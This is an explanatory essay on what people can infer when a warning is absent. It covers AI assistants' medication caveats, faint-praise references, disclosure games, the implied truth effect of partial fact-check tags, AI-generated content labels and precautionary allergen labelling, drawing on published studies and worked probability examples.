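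Improving a mediocre assistant can increase the number of people harmed, even when every user understands its policy perfectly. But the improvement is still worthwhile. People who ask a pharmacist only when the risk is above 5% are treating a bad interaction as 20 times as bad as a visit. If each visit counts as 1 and each bad interaction as 20, the total for the 1,000 users falls from 1,000 at a hit rate of 50% to 945 at 65% and 470 at 90%, because so many people avoid an unnecessary visit.

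Relying on a missing warning can do serious harm when users are mistaken about the assistant's policy. If they believe the assistant is careful when its caveats are actually off, nobody asks a pharmacist, and all 100 people with a hazardous pair take it. The harm is equivalent to 2,000 pharmacist visits, twice the burden if everyone had ignored the assistant and asked. An assistant that had never been careful would have done less damage, since nobody would have relied on its silence.

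### How users could learn the rates

To conclude that something is absent, people need to know how likely they would have been to notice it. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, but then wonders whether their nose is working. They sniff a mandarin, which they can smell, and become more confident that there are no durians, although they have learned only that their sense of smell works.

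The two warnings about ibuprofen showed the user with the three medicines that the assistant could warn about drug interactions and that nobody had switched its caveats off from the start. A user could also test this on purpose by asking about a pair they already know to be dangerous. But an assistant that knows about ibuprofen's interactions may not know about the one between aspirin and sertraline. Two warnings are also too few to show whether the assistant is careful or warns about practically everything.

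A long run of answers without warnings should make a user doubt that the assistant is careful, even though each answer alone would have seemed reassuring. If the questions are like those in the example, a careful assistant will give ten answers in a row without a warning only about 4% of the time, compared with 46% for a sparing assistant.

Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, tested whether people reason about absences in this way. Something that hasn't happened may be possible but not have happened yet, or it may never happen. In two experiments, they varied how strongly people should have expected the absence and asked them to judge the pattern in the data. People distinguished coincidences from meaningful absences much as a simple Bayesian model predicted, and less probable absences stood out more.

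People in an experiment about absences know to look for a pattern, which makes the task easier. The data record *When something is missing* (Hsu, 2010) describes a harder case. If you believe that everyone in a pub drinks both dark and light beer, you may never notice that one regular drinks only light, because each light beer fits your belief. It is similarly hard to notice that an assistant has stopped giving warnings, because no single answer without one is out of place.

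People generally notice what is present more easily than what is missing. Ben Shoshan and colleagues (2026) call this the feature-positive effect and describe it as a long-established finding. Mazor reports that in experiments where people look for a faint image, they are slower and less confident when they decide that it isn't there, even when they are right. Cherubini and colleagues (2013) describe a conjecture that this bias developed because most features are absent most of the time, so a feature's presence is usually more informative than its absence.

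Whether the bias would hurt an assistant's users depends on the warning policy. A sparing assistant's warning multiplies the odds of a hazard by six, while its silence reduces them by only about a quarter, so a user who attends only to warnings loses little. With a careful assistant, the same user would be ignoring the stronger evidence, because a warning multiplies the odds by 4.5 but silence divides them by eight.

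### Faint praise

A missing warning normally makes something look better, but other omissions can make it look worse. Harris, Corner and Hahn studied this using a reference for a university applicant. If a maths teacher recommends a student for a maths degree and mentions only that he is punctual, readers may think less of the student than before, even though punctuality is a good thing.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 Cardiff undergraduates a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle University. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place, both before and after reading a reference. In one group, a teacher who had taught him maths throughout his A-levels wrote that he was punctual and tried to look smart. In another, the same remark came from a tutor who met him once a term. In the third, the maths teacher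 strongly praised his mathematical ability before making the remark about punctuality.

The faint praise lowered James's rating when it was all the maths teacher wrote. It had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, who couldn't be expected to know about James's maths. It raised his rating when it followed the strong account, since the important information was no longer missing. Some students explained their ratings by pointing to what the teacher had left out.

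The students also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor would be to praise James's maths, criticise it or not mention it, both if he was good at maths and if he wasn't. Of the 62 students in the faint-praise groups who answered, 58 thought silence more likely if he was bad at it. That is limited evidence that the estimates explain the ratings, because at least 26 of the 58 were in the tutor's group, where ratings didn't reliably fall. Better evidence is that the estimates predicted each student's final rating moderately well, with a correlation of 0.43 and no adjustable parameters in the model.

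Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, later presented this analysis as a general account of when faint praise should backfire. On this account, the effect is an inference from critical missing evidence, so people who lower their opinion of James are not being irrational.

Their model allows for three messages instead of two: the speaker can say that something is so, say that it isn't, or not mention it. This matters for assistants, which sometimes state outright that a combination is safe. The simple rule counts that reassurance as "no warning", together with answers that don't address safety at all. To find out what the second kind of answer is worth, the user has to separate them:

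chance of silence = 1 − chance of a warning − chance of an explicit "safe"

Suppose the careful assistant never calls a hazardous pair safe, but explicitly reassures users about 75% of safe pairs and still warns about 20% of them. It then gives neither message for 5% of safe pairs and 10% of hazardous pairs. Silence is now twice as likely if there is a hazard, so it raises the estimated risk from 10% to about 18%. If the assistant reassured users about 70% of safe pairs instead, silence would leave the estimate at 10%.

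The symmetry problem, where the same omission seems to support opposite conclusions, can be resolved once the rates are known. The user who took the aspirin got an answer with no warning and no reassurance. If this assistant usually tells people when a combination is safe, reading that answer should have made the user more worried.

### Why economists expect silence to be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued for a more extreme response, that buyers should assume the worst about a product if the seller could prove its quality but doesn't. The argument holds only if sellers know the quality, can't lie about it and can reveal it cheaply.

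VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, illustrates the argument with restaurants that can choose whether to display their hygiene grades. Restaurants with an A will display it. Those with a B then have a reason to display theirs, so that customers don't take them for a C or worse, and the same reasoning continues down the grades, a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and buyers at first guess that a silent seller is a 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or 5 will reveal it. Buyers then realise that a silent seller must be a 1, 2 or 3 and lower their guess to 2, so the 3s reveal their quality too. Now only 1s and 2s are silent, so the guess falls to 1.5 and the 2s reveal theirs as well. This leaves the 1s, the only sellers with nothing to gain by revealing their quality.

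Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or sent nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when the guess was closer to the actual number. Participants played 45 rounds.

Unravelling was incomplete. Senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when they saw no number. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would respond, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. According to VoxEU, receivers had trouble anticipating what senders would hide and working out what a hidden number was likely to be.

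Receivers did better when they learned the true number after every round. Users of assistants rarely get such feedback. If an assistant gives no warning about taking two medicines together and the user feels fine afterward, the user doesn't know whether the combination was safe or they were lucky.

Real markets show a similar pattern. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that makers of healthier food use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of less healthy food often don't. Sellers also delay bad news or bury it in complicated information.

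### When silence is good news and when it is bad

The faint-praise experiment, the disclosure game and the missing warning all follow the same rule. Silence is evidence for whichever state of affairs makes it more likely. A maths teacher would be glad to praise a student's maths, so the lack of praise counts against the student. A pharmacist would mention a dangerous interaction, so the lack of a warning counts in favour of the medicines. (Gordon Pennycook and colleagues apply similar reasoning to news headlines without a warning tag.)

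The speaker's interests matter because they affect what the speaker would have said. Suppose a shop's AI assistant sells painkillers and never mentions their risks. It gives no warning whether a drug combination is safe or hazardous, so a missing warning shouldn't change the customer's estimate of the risk. If that estimate was 10% before the answer, it should still be 10% afterwards. Such silence isn't evidence of a hazard, although people sometimes treat it as sinister.

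If a shop would have advertised a favourable test result, its silence should raise the customer's estimate of risk. Suppose a manufacturer tests whether its painkiller interacts with sertraline, and the shop's assistant promotes every favourable result it has. If the assistant describes the painkiller at length and doesn't mention the test, the customer should suspect that the result was poor. The customer can draw this inference only if they know that the test took place. Otherwise, the assistant may be silent because there is no result to report, and its silence won't distinguish many safe products from dangerous ones.

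The economists' argument applies more directly to AI companies than to their assistants. A company with an excellent hit rate for medical warnings would gain by publishing it, much as a restaurant gains by displaying an A. Erlei and colleagues point out that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. If a company has measured its assistant's hit rate but not published it, that is some evidence that the rate is poor. But the company may never have measured it. Without a published rate, a user has little basis for assuming the careful policy's 1.4%. The sparing policy's 7.6% would be a safer starting point unless outside researchers have measured the assistant's caveats and found them reliable.

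## Does warning about some items make the rest more believable?

In December 2016, Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on news stories that fact-checkers had debunked. It couldn't tag every false story, because people can invent stories much faster than anyone can check them. The result was partial labelling, in which only some of the items that deserve a mark carry one. A reader who came to an untagged story after seeing a few tagged ones was in much the same position as the user who got two warnings about ibuprofen and none about aspirin with sertraline.

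In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) report two large experiments in which tagging some false headlines made people believe the untagged ones more.

### What an untagged headline could mean

In Pennycook and colleagues' model, a reader who sees an untagged headline doesn't know whether fact-checkers examined it and passed it or never looked at it. The reader starts with some belief about whether the headline is true, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it based on how likely they think fact-checkers are to have examined the headline and how often they think fact-checkers make mistakes.

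Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines, expects half to be true, and thinks that fact-checkers have examined half of each kind without making any mistakes. The fact-checkers will have tagged 25 of the 50 false headlines. That leaves 75 untagged headlines, of which 50 are true, so the reader should now give an untagged headline a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. The chance rises because the untagged group contains fewer false headlines, so the reader doesn't have to assume that anyone checked this particular one.

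The larger the share of headlines a reader thinks fact-checkers examined, the more a missing warning raises the chance that a headline is true. If the reader thought they had examined only one in a hundred, the chance would barely move from 50%. Mistakes by the fact-checkers would also make the rise smaller, but it would disappear only if they did no better than guessing.

In this model, the fact-checkers could fix the problem by also putting a "TRUE" tag on the 25 true headlines they had examined. The untagged group would then contain 25 true headlines and 25 false ones. A missing tag would mean only that nobody had checked the headline, so the reader's estimate should stay at 50%.

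### The two experiments

Pennycook and colleagues ran the first experiment in the summer of 2017 with 5,271 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated. One group saw six of the twelve false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", as on Facebook. A control group saw no tags.

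On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the rated accuracy of a false headline by 0.032. Untagged headlines gained 0.011, a very small effect that was about the same for true and false ones. Participants rated untagged false headlines as accurate 22.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% in the control group. Perfect reasoners who knew that half the false headlines had tags would have doubled their estimate of the odds that an untagged headline was true.

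Pennycook and colleagues point out that many people may have overlooked the tag or not understood it. When they asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline, and about half thought that nobody had checked it yet.

The second experiment, in February 2019, used tags that were harder to miss. The 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them true, and was asked whether they would consider sharing each one. In one group, 12 of the 16 false headlines had "FALSE" stamped across the picture in red. Another group saw those stamps and also a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. Pennycook and colleagues told everyone that the fact-checking website Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained the tagging rule. People who saw only "FALSE"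 tags therefore knew that an untagged headline had either passed the check or not been checked.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | False, tagged | False, untagged | True, untagged | True, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | – | 29.8% | 40.9% | – |
| "FALSE" tags only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% | – |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" tags | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" tags, willingness to share an untagged false headline rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. Leaving a headline untagged increased willingness to share it about as much as tagging it "TRUE" did in the third group, and a statistical test found no difference between the two increases.

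Adding "TRUE" tags removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicts, and slightly reversed it. People were less willing to share untagged headlines than if there had been no tags. Judgements of accuracy can't easily explain the reversal, because half of the untagged headlines in this group were true, the same as in the full set. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that something besides perceived accuracy affects sharing. For instance, people may worry about what their friends will think if they share an unverified story.

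The participants' own explanations also fit the model. In the group that saw only "FALSE" tags, 38.3% said that fact-checkers had examined and verified the untagged headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group that also saw "TRUE" tags.

The 38.3% who chose "checked and verified" were partly right. If Snopes had checked 75% of the 32 headlines, it had checked 24. Only 12 of those had a "FALSE" tag, so the other 12 must have passed and been among the 20 untagged headlines. That made "checked and verified" a better answer than "unchecked". The question also offered "something else", and the best answer was that some untagged headlines were unchecked and some had passed. Only 6.3% of participants wrote something like that in their own words.

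### Why sound reasoning can still do harm

In the second experiment, half of all the headlines were true, but in the group that saw only "FALSE" tags, 16 of the 20 untagged headlines were true. By the odds rule for missing warnings, a headline with an even chance of being true should have risen to 80% once the reader saw that it had no tag. MIT News quotes David Rand, a co-author of the study, making the same point, that the effect "is actually perfectly rational".

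The reader can't tell the four untagged false headlines from the sixteen true ones. Someone who gives each of the twenty an 80% chance of being true is right on average but far too confident in the four false ones.

The tags still did more good than harm. Based on the percentages in the table, the average person would have shared 4.8 of the 16 false headlines without tags, 3.4 with "FALSE" tags and 2.7 with both kinds. They would have shared 6.5 true headlines without tags, 7.1 with "FALSE" tags and 6.9 with both kinds.

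That benefit depended on tagging three-quarters of the false headlines, which no social media company could hope to do. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that tagging fewer than a third would increase belief in false news on average. Based on the accuracy ratings from their first experiment, the threshold is closer to a quarter. Both estimates hold only if the implied truth effect stays the same size when tags become rare, and they acknowledge that it may shrink if people think most headlines go unchecked.

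The effect should be too small to cause net harm for a reader who knows how rare the tags are. Suppose half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers tag a tenth of the false ones. A reader who knows this will give untagged headlines a 53% chance of being true and tagged ones no chance. Their average belief in a false headline then falls from 50% to 47%. If the reader wrongly thinks that fact-checkers tag half of the false headlines, they will give untagged ones a 67% chance, and their average belief in a false headline rises to 60%. Tags do net harm only when people overestimate how many false items get tagged.

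Facebook's users could make that mistake in several ways. A leaked company email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, so new stories spread without tags. Fact-checkers also tend to tag only blatant fabrications. A slanted account of a real event would have no tag even if they had examined it carefully, and a reader could take the missing tag as a sign that the account was fair.

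### Why other studies have found so little

Martel and Rand (2023) review the research on warning labels in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and conclude that labels generally reduce how much people believe and share false posts. The evidence that labels also affect unlabelled items is much less consistent.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, looked for such an effect in a May 2017 survey of 2,994 people from Mechanical Turk. Most participants saw six false headlines and three true ones. In the groups with tags, four of the false headlines were marked either "Disputed" or "Rated false". The tags had no statistically significant effect on belief in the two untagged false headlines or the true ones.

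This result is weaker evidence against the implied truth effect than it seems. In the study by Clayton and colleagues, belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 on a four-point scale when other headlines had "Disputed" tags, and by 0.04 when they had "Rated false" tags. The effect that Pennycook and colleagues found in their first experiment is about 0.03 when converted to the same scale. Clayton and colleagues say their study wasn't precise enough to detect an effect of that size. The two results are compatible, and the larger study, by Pennycook and colleagues, had a better chance of detecting such a small effect.

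Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles, which resembles a standing notice because it doesn't single out any headline. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. The warning made people more doubtful of both but no better at telling them apart.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also found no spillover. Their first study had 1,976 American participants, and one group saw "false" labels on every false headline. Only true headlines were left unlabeled, so people in this group would have been right to trust those headlines more, but they didn't measurably do so.

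Altay and Gilardi mainly studied labels showing that AI had written a headline. These labels reduced belief and willingness to share by about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for "false" labels. The AI labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. But in both experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, the implied truth effect was only about a third as large as the effect of the warning. At that ratio, the AI labels would produce a spillover of only about 0.9 points. In Altay and Gilardi's second study, which had about 3,000 participants, the estimated spillover was 0.04 on a six-point scale, or 0.8 points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 2.2 points.

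The second study's design made it even harder to find a difference. Altay and Gilardi told all participants, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled. The control group then saw no labels and could conclude that people had written every headline. Both groups therefore had the same reason to trust an unlabelled headline, so comparing them couldn't show how strong that reason was.

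These studies suggest that the implied truth effect is real but usually small when labels are subtle or give little information about truth. The clearest result came from conspicuous tags, a stated rule and high coverage, when a missing tag is the best evidence that an item is true. But participants were also asked about sharing rather than accuracy, so it's impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

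### Labels on AI-generated images

The European Union and China have both introduced rules for labelling AI-generated content, partly to limit misinformation. An "AI-generated" label describes how an image was made. The claim in the caption may be true or false whether or not the image is labelled, so a missing label should count as weak evidence at most that the claim is true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested how people interpret these labels. They showed 24 social media posts, each with an image and a claim, to 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half of the claims with each kind of image were true. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. For the main analysis, the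 researchers combined the two groups that saw labels.

The labels raised the rate at which people rejected false claims with AI-generated images from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones (z = −3.15, p = .002). The regression coefficients imply that the odds of rejecting a false claim with a human-made image fell by roughly 15%, or about three percentage points. That drop is about as large as the gain on false claims with AI-generated images.

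Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity, a measure on which zero means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. They were no less confident in their answers.

Unlike the people in the headline experiments, these participants had no good reason in the posts themselves to trust an unlabelled item. Exactly half of the claims were true whether or not their images were labelled, so a missing label was no evidence that a claim was true. Participants may have trusted unlabelled items because they had already heard about AI-generated fakes elsewhere.

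This may not have been an implied truth effect. If people thought a missing label meant that a claim was true, they should also have become more likely to believe true claims with human-made images, but they didn't. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the labels may instead have drawn people's attention to the dangers of AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photo out of context. The effect was also unusually large, about the same size as the labels' benefit rather than a third of it.

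Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a spillover where Altay and Gilardi didn't, and they suggest this is because misleading images may affect people differently from misleading text. The instructions may also matter. Höltervennhoff and colleagues described the task as identifying posts with false claims. People generally assume that what they are told is relevant, so participants had some reason to treat the label as a hint about which claims were false. Altay and Gilardi's participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

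Other large studies of AI labels don't settle the disagreement, because they didn't measure whether labelling some items makes the unlabelled ones more believable. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed each of 3,861 British adults a single article, so nobody saw a labelled article next to an unlabelled one. A label made people think the article was less accurate. *Labeling AI-generated media online* compares several labels on misleading AI-generated images and reports that all of them reduced belief in the posts that carried them. Such labels could quite possibly work well on those posts and still mislead people about the rest.

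On real platforms, a missing AI label is poor evidence even about where an image came from. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. At that rate, someone who thinks a video has a 20% chance of being a deepfake should lower that only to about 14% after seeing no label, even if the platforms never label real videos by mistake.

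One response is to label human-made content too, much as the "TRUE" tags marked true headlines. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, and YouTube already adds "Captured with a camera" to some videos whose origin it can confirm. Labeling both kinds of content could make it clearer that an unlabeled image is of unknown origin, but it would not stop people from confusing an image's origin with the truth of its caption.

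### What carries over to an assistant's caveats

*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that is closer to an assistant than a feed of headlines is. It highlights possible fallacies on a single web page, and one person who tried it said readers might assume the rest of the page was fine. Its designers considered using fewer highlights and having people read the page before seeing any. They acknowledged that reading first could backfire, because people are slow to give up beliefs they have already formed.

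When an assistant adds caveats to some of its answers, users can likewise infer something from the lack of caveats on the others. The model's basic logic applies here too, since it requires only that people expect a caveat to be more likely when something is wrong. But an assistant adds caveats to its own answers, whereas Snopes checks other people's stories.

Users could infer more from a missing caveat than readers infer from a missing tag. About half of the people whom Pennycook and colleagues asked in their first experiment thought that nobody had checked the untagged headlines yet. Users are less likely to think of that explanation when the assistant has just written the answer itself. They may assume that it considered the whole answer and found nothing to add.

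Yet the user has less reason to make that inference. A fact-checker can catch a newspaper's mistake because the two have different sources and blind spots. If an assistant has never learned that aspirin and sertraline interact, it will give bad advice and omit the warning for the same reason. It is least likely to add a caveat when it is confidently wrong.

A caveat may also change what the user thinks of the assistant as a whole, whereas readers learn little about one website when Snopes disputes a headline from another. If an assistant says it isn't sure about a dose, the user might trust its other answers less because it has shown a weakness, or more because it has admitted one. Either reaction could be stronger than the implied truth effect, but the headline experiments can't show whether it is.

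People also encounter the items differently. Participants judged a couple of dozen unrelated headlines in a few minutes, and a tag on one headline had no bearing on whether another needed one. In a conversation, a caveat may be missing because an earlier one still applies, and the user can ask a follow-up question such as "Did you check for interactions?" Over months of use, people might learn to read more into missing caveats, or they might stop noticing them. Clayton and colleagues note that they didn't study effects over time.

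Users also usually have no published figure for how often an assistant warns when it should, whereas participants in the second experiment knew how the tags worked. The first experiment, in which people had to guess what the tags covered, is therefore the better comparison, and it found an average effect of about one percentage point. With an assistant, the average matters less than how many users greatly overestimate how often it warns.

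Most of an assistant's answers may also need no caveat, whereas half the headlines in these experiments were false. If 95% of answers are fine, even a perfect warning policy can raise a user's confidence in an answer without a caveat only from 95% to 100%. Experiments that measure average trust could easily miss that change, although it would matter a great deal to someone who received one of the bad answers.

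The nearest equivalent of a "TRUE" tag would be a statement such as "I checked for interactions between these two and found none", which the assistant would add only when it had checked. In the second experiment, "TRUE" tags lowered people's willingness to share untagged true headlines from about 41% to 35%. If an assistant made such statements, users might begin to doubt correct answers without them.

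## Do people treat a product without a warning as safe?

Most developed countries make manufacturers declare the most common allergens, so a shopper with a nut allergy can check the ingredients list to see whether a biscuit recipe includes nuts. But biscuits made without nuts can pick up traces from a production line that also makes nut biscuits. Manufacturers warn about this with precautionary allergen labels such as "may contain nuts", and a shopper who finds no such label has to decide what its absence means.

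### Why some packets have no label

Precautionary allergen labelling is voluntary in most countries. *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content* (Allen, Turner and colleagues, 2014) compared national rules and found that only Switzerland, Japan, Argentina and South Africa regulated it. Elsewhere, manufacturers largely decided how much contamination justified a warning and how to word it. One American survey found 25 different wordings.

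A food packet may have no allergen warning because the manufacturer checked and found almost no risk, because nobody checked, or because the manufacturer had bad information. In late 2010 and early 2011, at least six Australians with peanut allergies reacted to seafood products coated in crumbs from a Beijing company. The crumbs contained soy flour, which had apparently picked up peanut after a firm further up the supply chain changed its production line. The seafood companies presumably didn't know the crumbs contained peanut.

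Allen and colleagues also collected studies that tested foods both with and without the label:

| Foods tested | Allergen found in labelled foods | Allergen found in unlabelled foods |
|---|---|---|
| Biscuits and chocolate from ten European countries (peanut) | 32% | 25% |
| Packaged foods (milk, egg or peanut) | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Packaged foods in Ireland (various allergens) | 6.5% | 11% |

In the European study, a shopper who ignored labels would have faced a risk between 25% and 32%, so choosing an unlabelled packet could have lowered it by seven points at most. The label was more useful in the next study, where unlabelled foods had about a third of the contamination rate of labelled ones. In Ireland the unlabelled foods had the higher rate, but the comparison is based on about 12 products against 7, and the difference could easily be chance.

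How far a shopper could trust a missing warning also depended on the allergen. When Britain's Food Standards Agency tested packaged foods, it found traces of milk and gluten in some products without a warning but no peanut or hazelnut, according to FoodNavigator's *What does 'may contain' mean?* (2014). Just under half of the products with a nut warning had no detectable nut either. These tests show whether an allergen is present, but not whether there is enough to cause a reaction. Still, Allen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a warning doesn't mean a food is safe, and that consumers and doctors hear too little about this.

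### What allergic shoppers conclude

Giovanni Zurzolo, who studies food allergy in Australia, asked members of a national allergy organisation about their reactions to packaged food. In over half of the cases of anaphylaxis they reported, the packet had no warning about the likely trigger. In FoodNavigator-Asia's *Allergen information concern* (2019), Zurzolo said this was worrying because allergic consumers "would consider these products safe". People with allergies probably eat far more food without warnings than with them, so the figure doesn't show that food without warnings is more dangerous. It also doesn't show whether allergic consumers do consider these products safe.

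Many people affected by food allergies don't assume that a product without a warning is safe. Graham, Waserman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling*, questioned 1,080 Canadians who had a food allergy or cared for a child with one. Of these, 45% said that a product without a precautionary label could be unsafe, and 44% knew that such labels were voluntary. The other 55% didn't necessarily think unlabelled products were safe, because some may have been unsure.

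Shoppers' choices suggest that a missing label still reassures some of them. Among the Canadians who sometimes bought products with a precautionary label, 35% said their decision depended partly on whether a similar product was available without one. That only makes sense if they thought the unlabelled product was less risky, though not necessarily risk-free.

For *Using 'may contain' labelling to inform food choice*, Barnett, Muncer and colleagues (2011) went shopping with 32 British adults with nut allergies and asked them to think aloud. They then interviewed them at home and showed them 13 products that posed a dilemma. How these shoppers interpreted a missing "may contain" label depended heavily on who made the product. One woman tended to trust companies that didn't use the label, since so many others put it on everything. Another was nervous about foreign packaging without the label,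 because she took the warnings as a sign that "people are checking my food".

Both reactions are reasonable. A warning is evidence about the food, and also evidence that somebody checked it. If the shopper already believes that the company checks its products, a missing label suggests the food is safe. If she doesn't, it may mean only that nobody checked. Some of the Canadians reasoned like the second woman, and said the labels made them more confident that a company was managing allergens.

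Shoppers also drew conclusions from the absence of a stronger warning. One man bought cookies marked "may contain traces of nuts" because he trusted the supermarket and thought it would have used a stronger warning if the risk were real. Others took "may contain traces" less seriously than "may contain nuts". In another British survey, which Allen and colleagues cite, 60% of parents of children with nut allergies avoided foods labelled "may contain traces", but only 40% avoided foods with less direct wording, such as "made in a factory that uses nuts".

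Allen and colleagues found little correlation between the wording of the warning on a packet and the risk of contamination. In one American study, foods labelled "prepared in a shared facility" were contaminated most often. The shoppers had assumed that manufacturers choose the wording to match the risk, as a careful speaker would. A user makes the same assumption when they take an assistant's "you may want to check with a pharmacist" to mean that the danger is minor, because otherwise it would have said "don't take these together".

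### Checked products that look unchecked

Some Australian manufacturers use a scheme called VITAL, which calculates how much of an allergen could end up in a product and compares it with a reference dose. If the amount is above that dose, the manufacturer adds "may be present". If it is below, the packet carries no warning, so it looks like a packet from a company that never did an assessment. Allen and colleagues consider this the scheme's greatest limitation for shoppers. Zurzolo, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *The practice and perception of precautionary allergen labelling*, raise the same problem for Australasian products in general.

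In a separate article, Zurzolo and colleagues estimate that at least 30% of products may have gone through a risk assessment but have no precautionary statement. They propose "permissive labelling", a positive mark for products that a manufacturer has assessed and found safe. The mark would work like the "TRUE" tags in the headline experiments.

An expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies recommended a symbol showing that a risk assessment had taken place. The industry association FoodDrinkEurope, in *Precautionary Allergen Labelling (PAL)* (2024), agrees that shoppers need to be confident that a label's presence or absence results from a risk assessment. But it opposes the symbol, which it thinks could confuse people and increase risk. Without some such mark, shoppers would seem to have little basis for that confidence unless the law required every manufacturer to do the assessment.

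### When a rule fixes the meaning

Japan banned "may contain" statements in 2002 and required manufacturers to declare regulated allergens above 10 parts per million, whether they were ingredients or contamination. Switzerland set its limit for allergens other than gluten at 1,000 parts per million. If manufacturers obeyed these rules, a missing declaration meant that any regulated allergen was within the limit, but the Swiss limit was a hundred times higher than Japan's. Allen and colleagues calculate that a 100-gram serving just under the Swiss limit could cause a reaction in up to half of people with a peanut allergy. Even under the Japanese limit, ten grams of food could contain enough milk protein to affect one in ten milk-allergic children under three and a half.

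So a fixed rule makes a missing warning informative, but not necessarily reassuring. A shopper has to know where the limit is and whether it protects them, and needs some reason to think that companies follow the rule. Argentina banned precautionary labels in 2010, yet *Characteristics of Allergen Labelling and Precautionary Allergen Labelling in Packaged Food Products* reports them on 38.2% of the Argentine products surveyed, one of the highest rates among the Latin American countries it covered.

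On July 7, 2026, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards on behalf of the UN's food and health agencies, agreed on guidelines for these labels. According to FAO's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance*, manufacturers should use one only if a scientific risk assessment shows that a risk remains after good allergen management. The Kerry Health and Nutrition Institute, part of a food ingredients company, adds that they shouldn't use one when contamination is at or below a set level.

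Restricting the label in this way mainly reduces false alarms, but what someone can learn from a missing warning depends much more on the hit rate, as the calculations about medicine warnings showed. A missing label will become more trustworthy only if manufacturers also assess the products they leave unlabelled, because a company that skips the assessment will still produce a packet without a warning.

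The limits also don't protect everyone. The agencies' experts proposed a limit of 2 milligrams of peanut protein, roughly the dose at which 5% of people with the allergy would react. Graham and colleagues point out that for those 5%, a missing label could mean either that the food contains no peanut or that it contains enough to make them ill. The overall risk to people with peanut allergy is small, at about 2.3 cases of anaphylaxis per 1,000 exposures to the 5% dose. But many of the Canadians in the survey were reluctant to buy food with even a tiny amount of their allergen, and they may assume that an unlabelled product has none.

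Experts haven't settled how to correct that assumption. HCPLive's *WAO Delphi Consensus Endorses ED05-Based Allergen Labelling* (2026) reports that a panel of 35 experts convened by the World Allergy Organization reached 70% agreement that consumers need to know about the remaining risk below the limit, but couldn't agree on how to tell them. A two-tier label didn't win enough support.

Nutrition warnings are simpler because the limit depends on the food, not on the sensitivity of the person eating it. Since 2016, Chile has required black octagons on the front of packaged foods that are high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Under the final limits, a solid food with added sugar needs the sugar octagon above 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams. A biscuit without that octagon should therefore contain no more than 10 grams per 100 grams, but it could contain 9.9, and the missing sugar octagon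 doesn't indicate how much salt it has. The rule also exempts foods with no added sugar, salt or saturated fat, so plain fruit juice can be very sugary and have no octagon.

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that Chilean shoppers switched from products with warning labels to products without them, mostly where they had wrongly believed the labelled product was healthy. This doesn't establish that shoppers came to think better of the unlabelled food, since thinking worse of the labelled food would have had the same effect on sales. Many manufacturers also changed their recipes to get just below a limit that triggered a label. The absence of a label was still accurate, but more of the unlabelled foods were now borderline.

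### The same product with and without a warning

In shops, it is hard to separate the effect of a warning from other differences between products, but an experiment can change only the label. Wogalter, Jarrard and Simpson (1994), in *Influence of Warning Label Signal Words on Perceived Hazard Level*, told participants they were taking part in market research and had them rate labels from household products. People judged a product more hazardous when its label had a signal word such as "DANGER" or "CAUTION" than when it had none, so leaving the word off made the same product seem safer by comparison.

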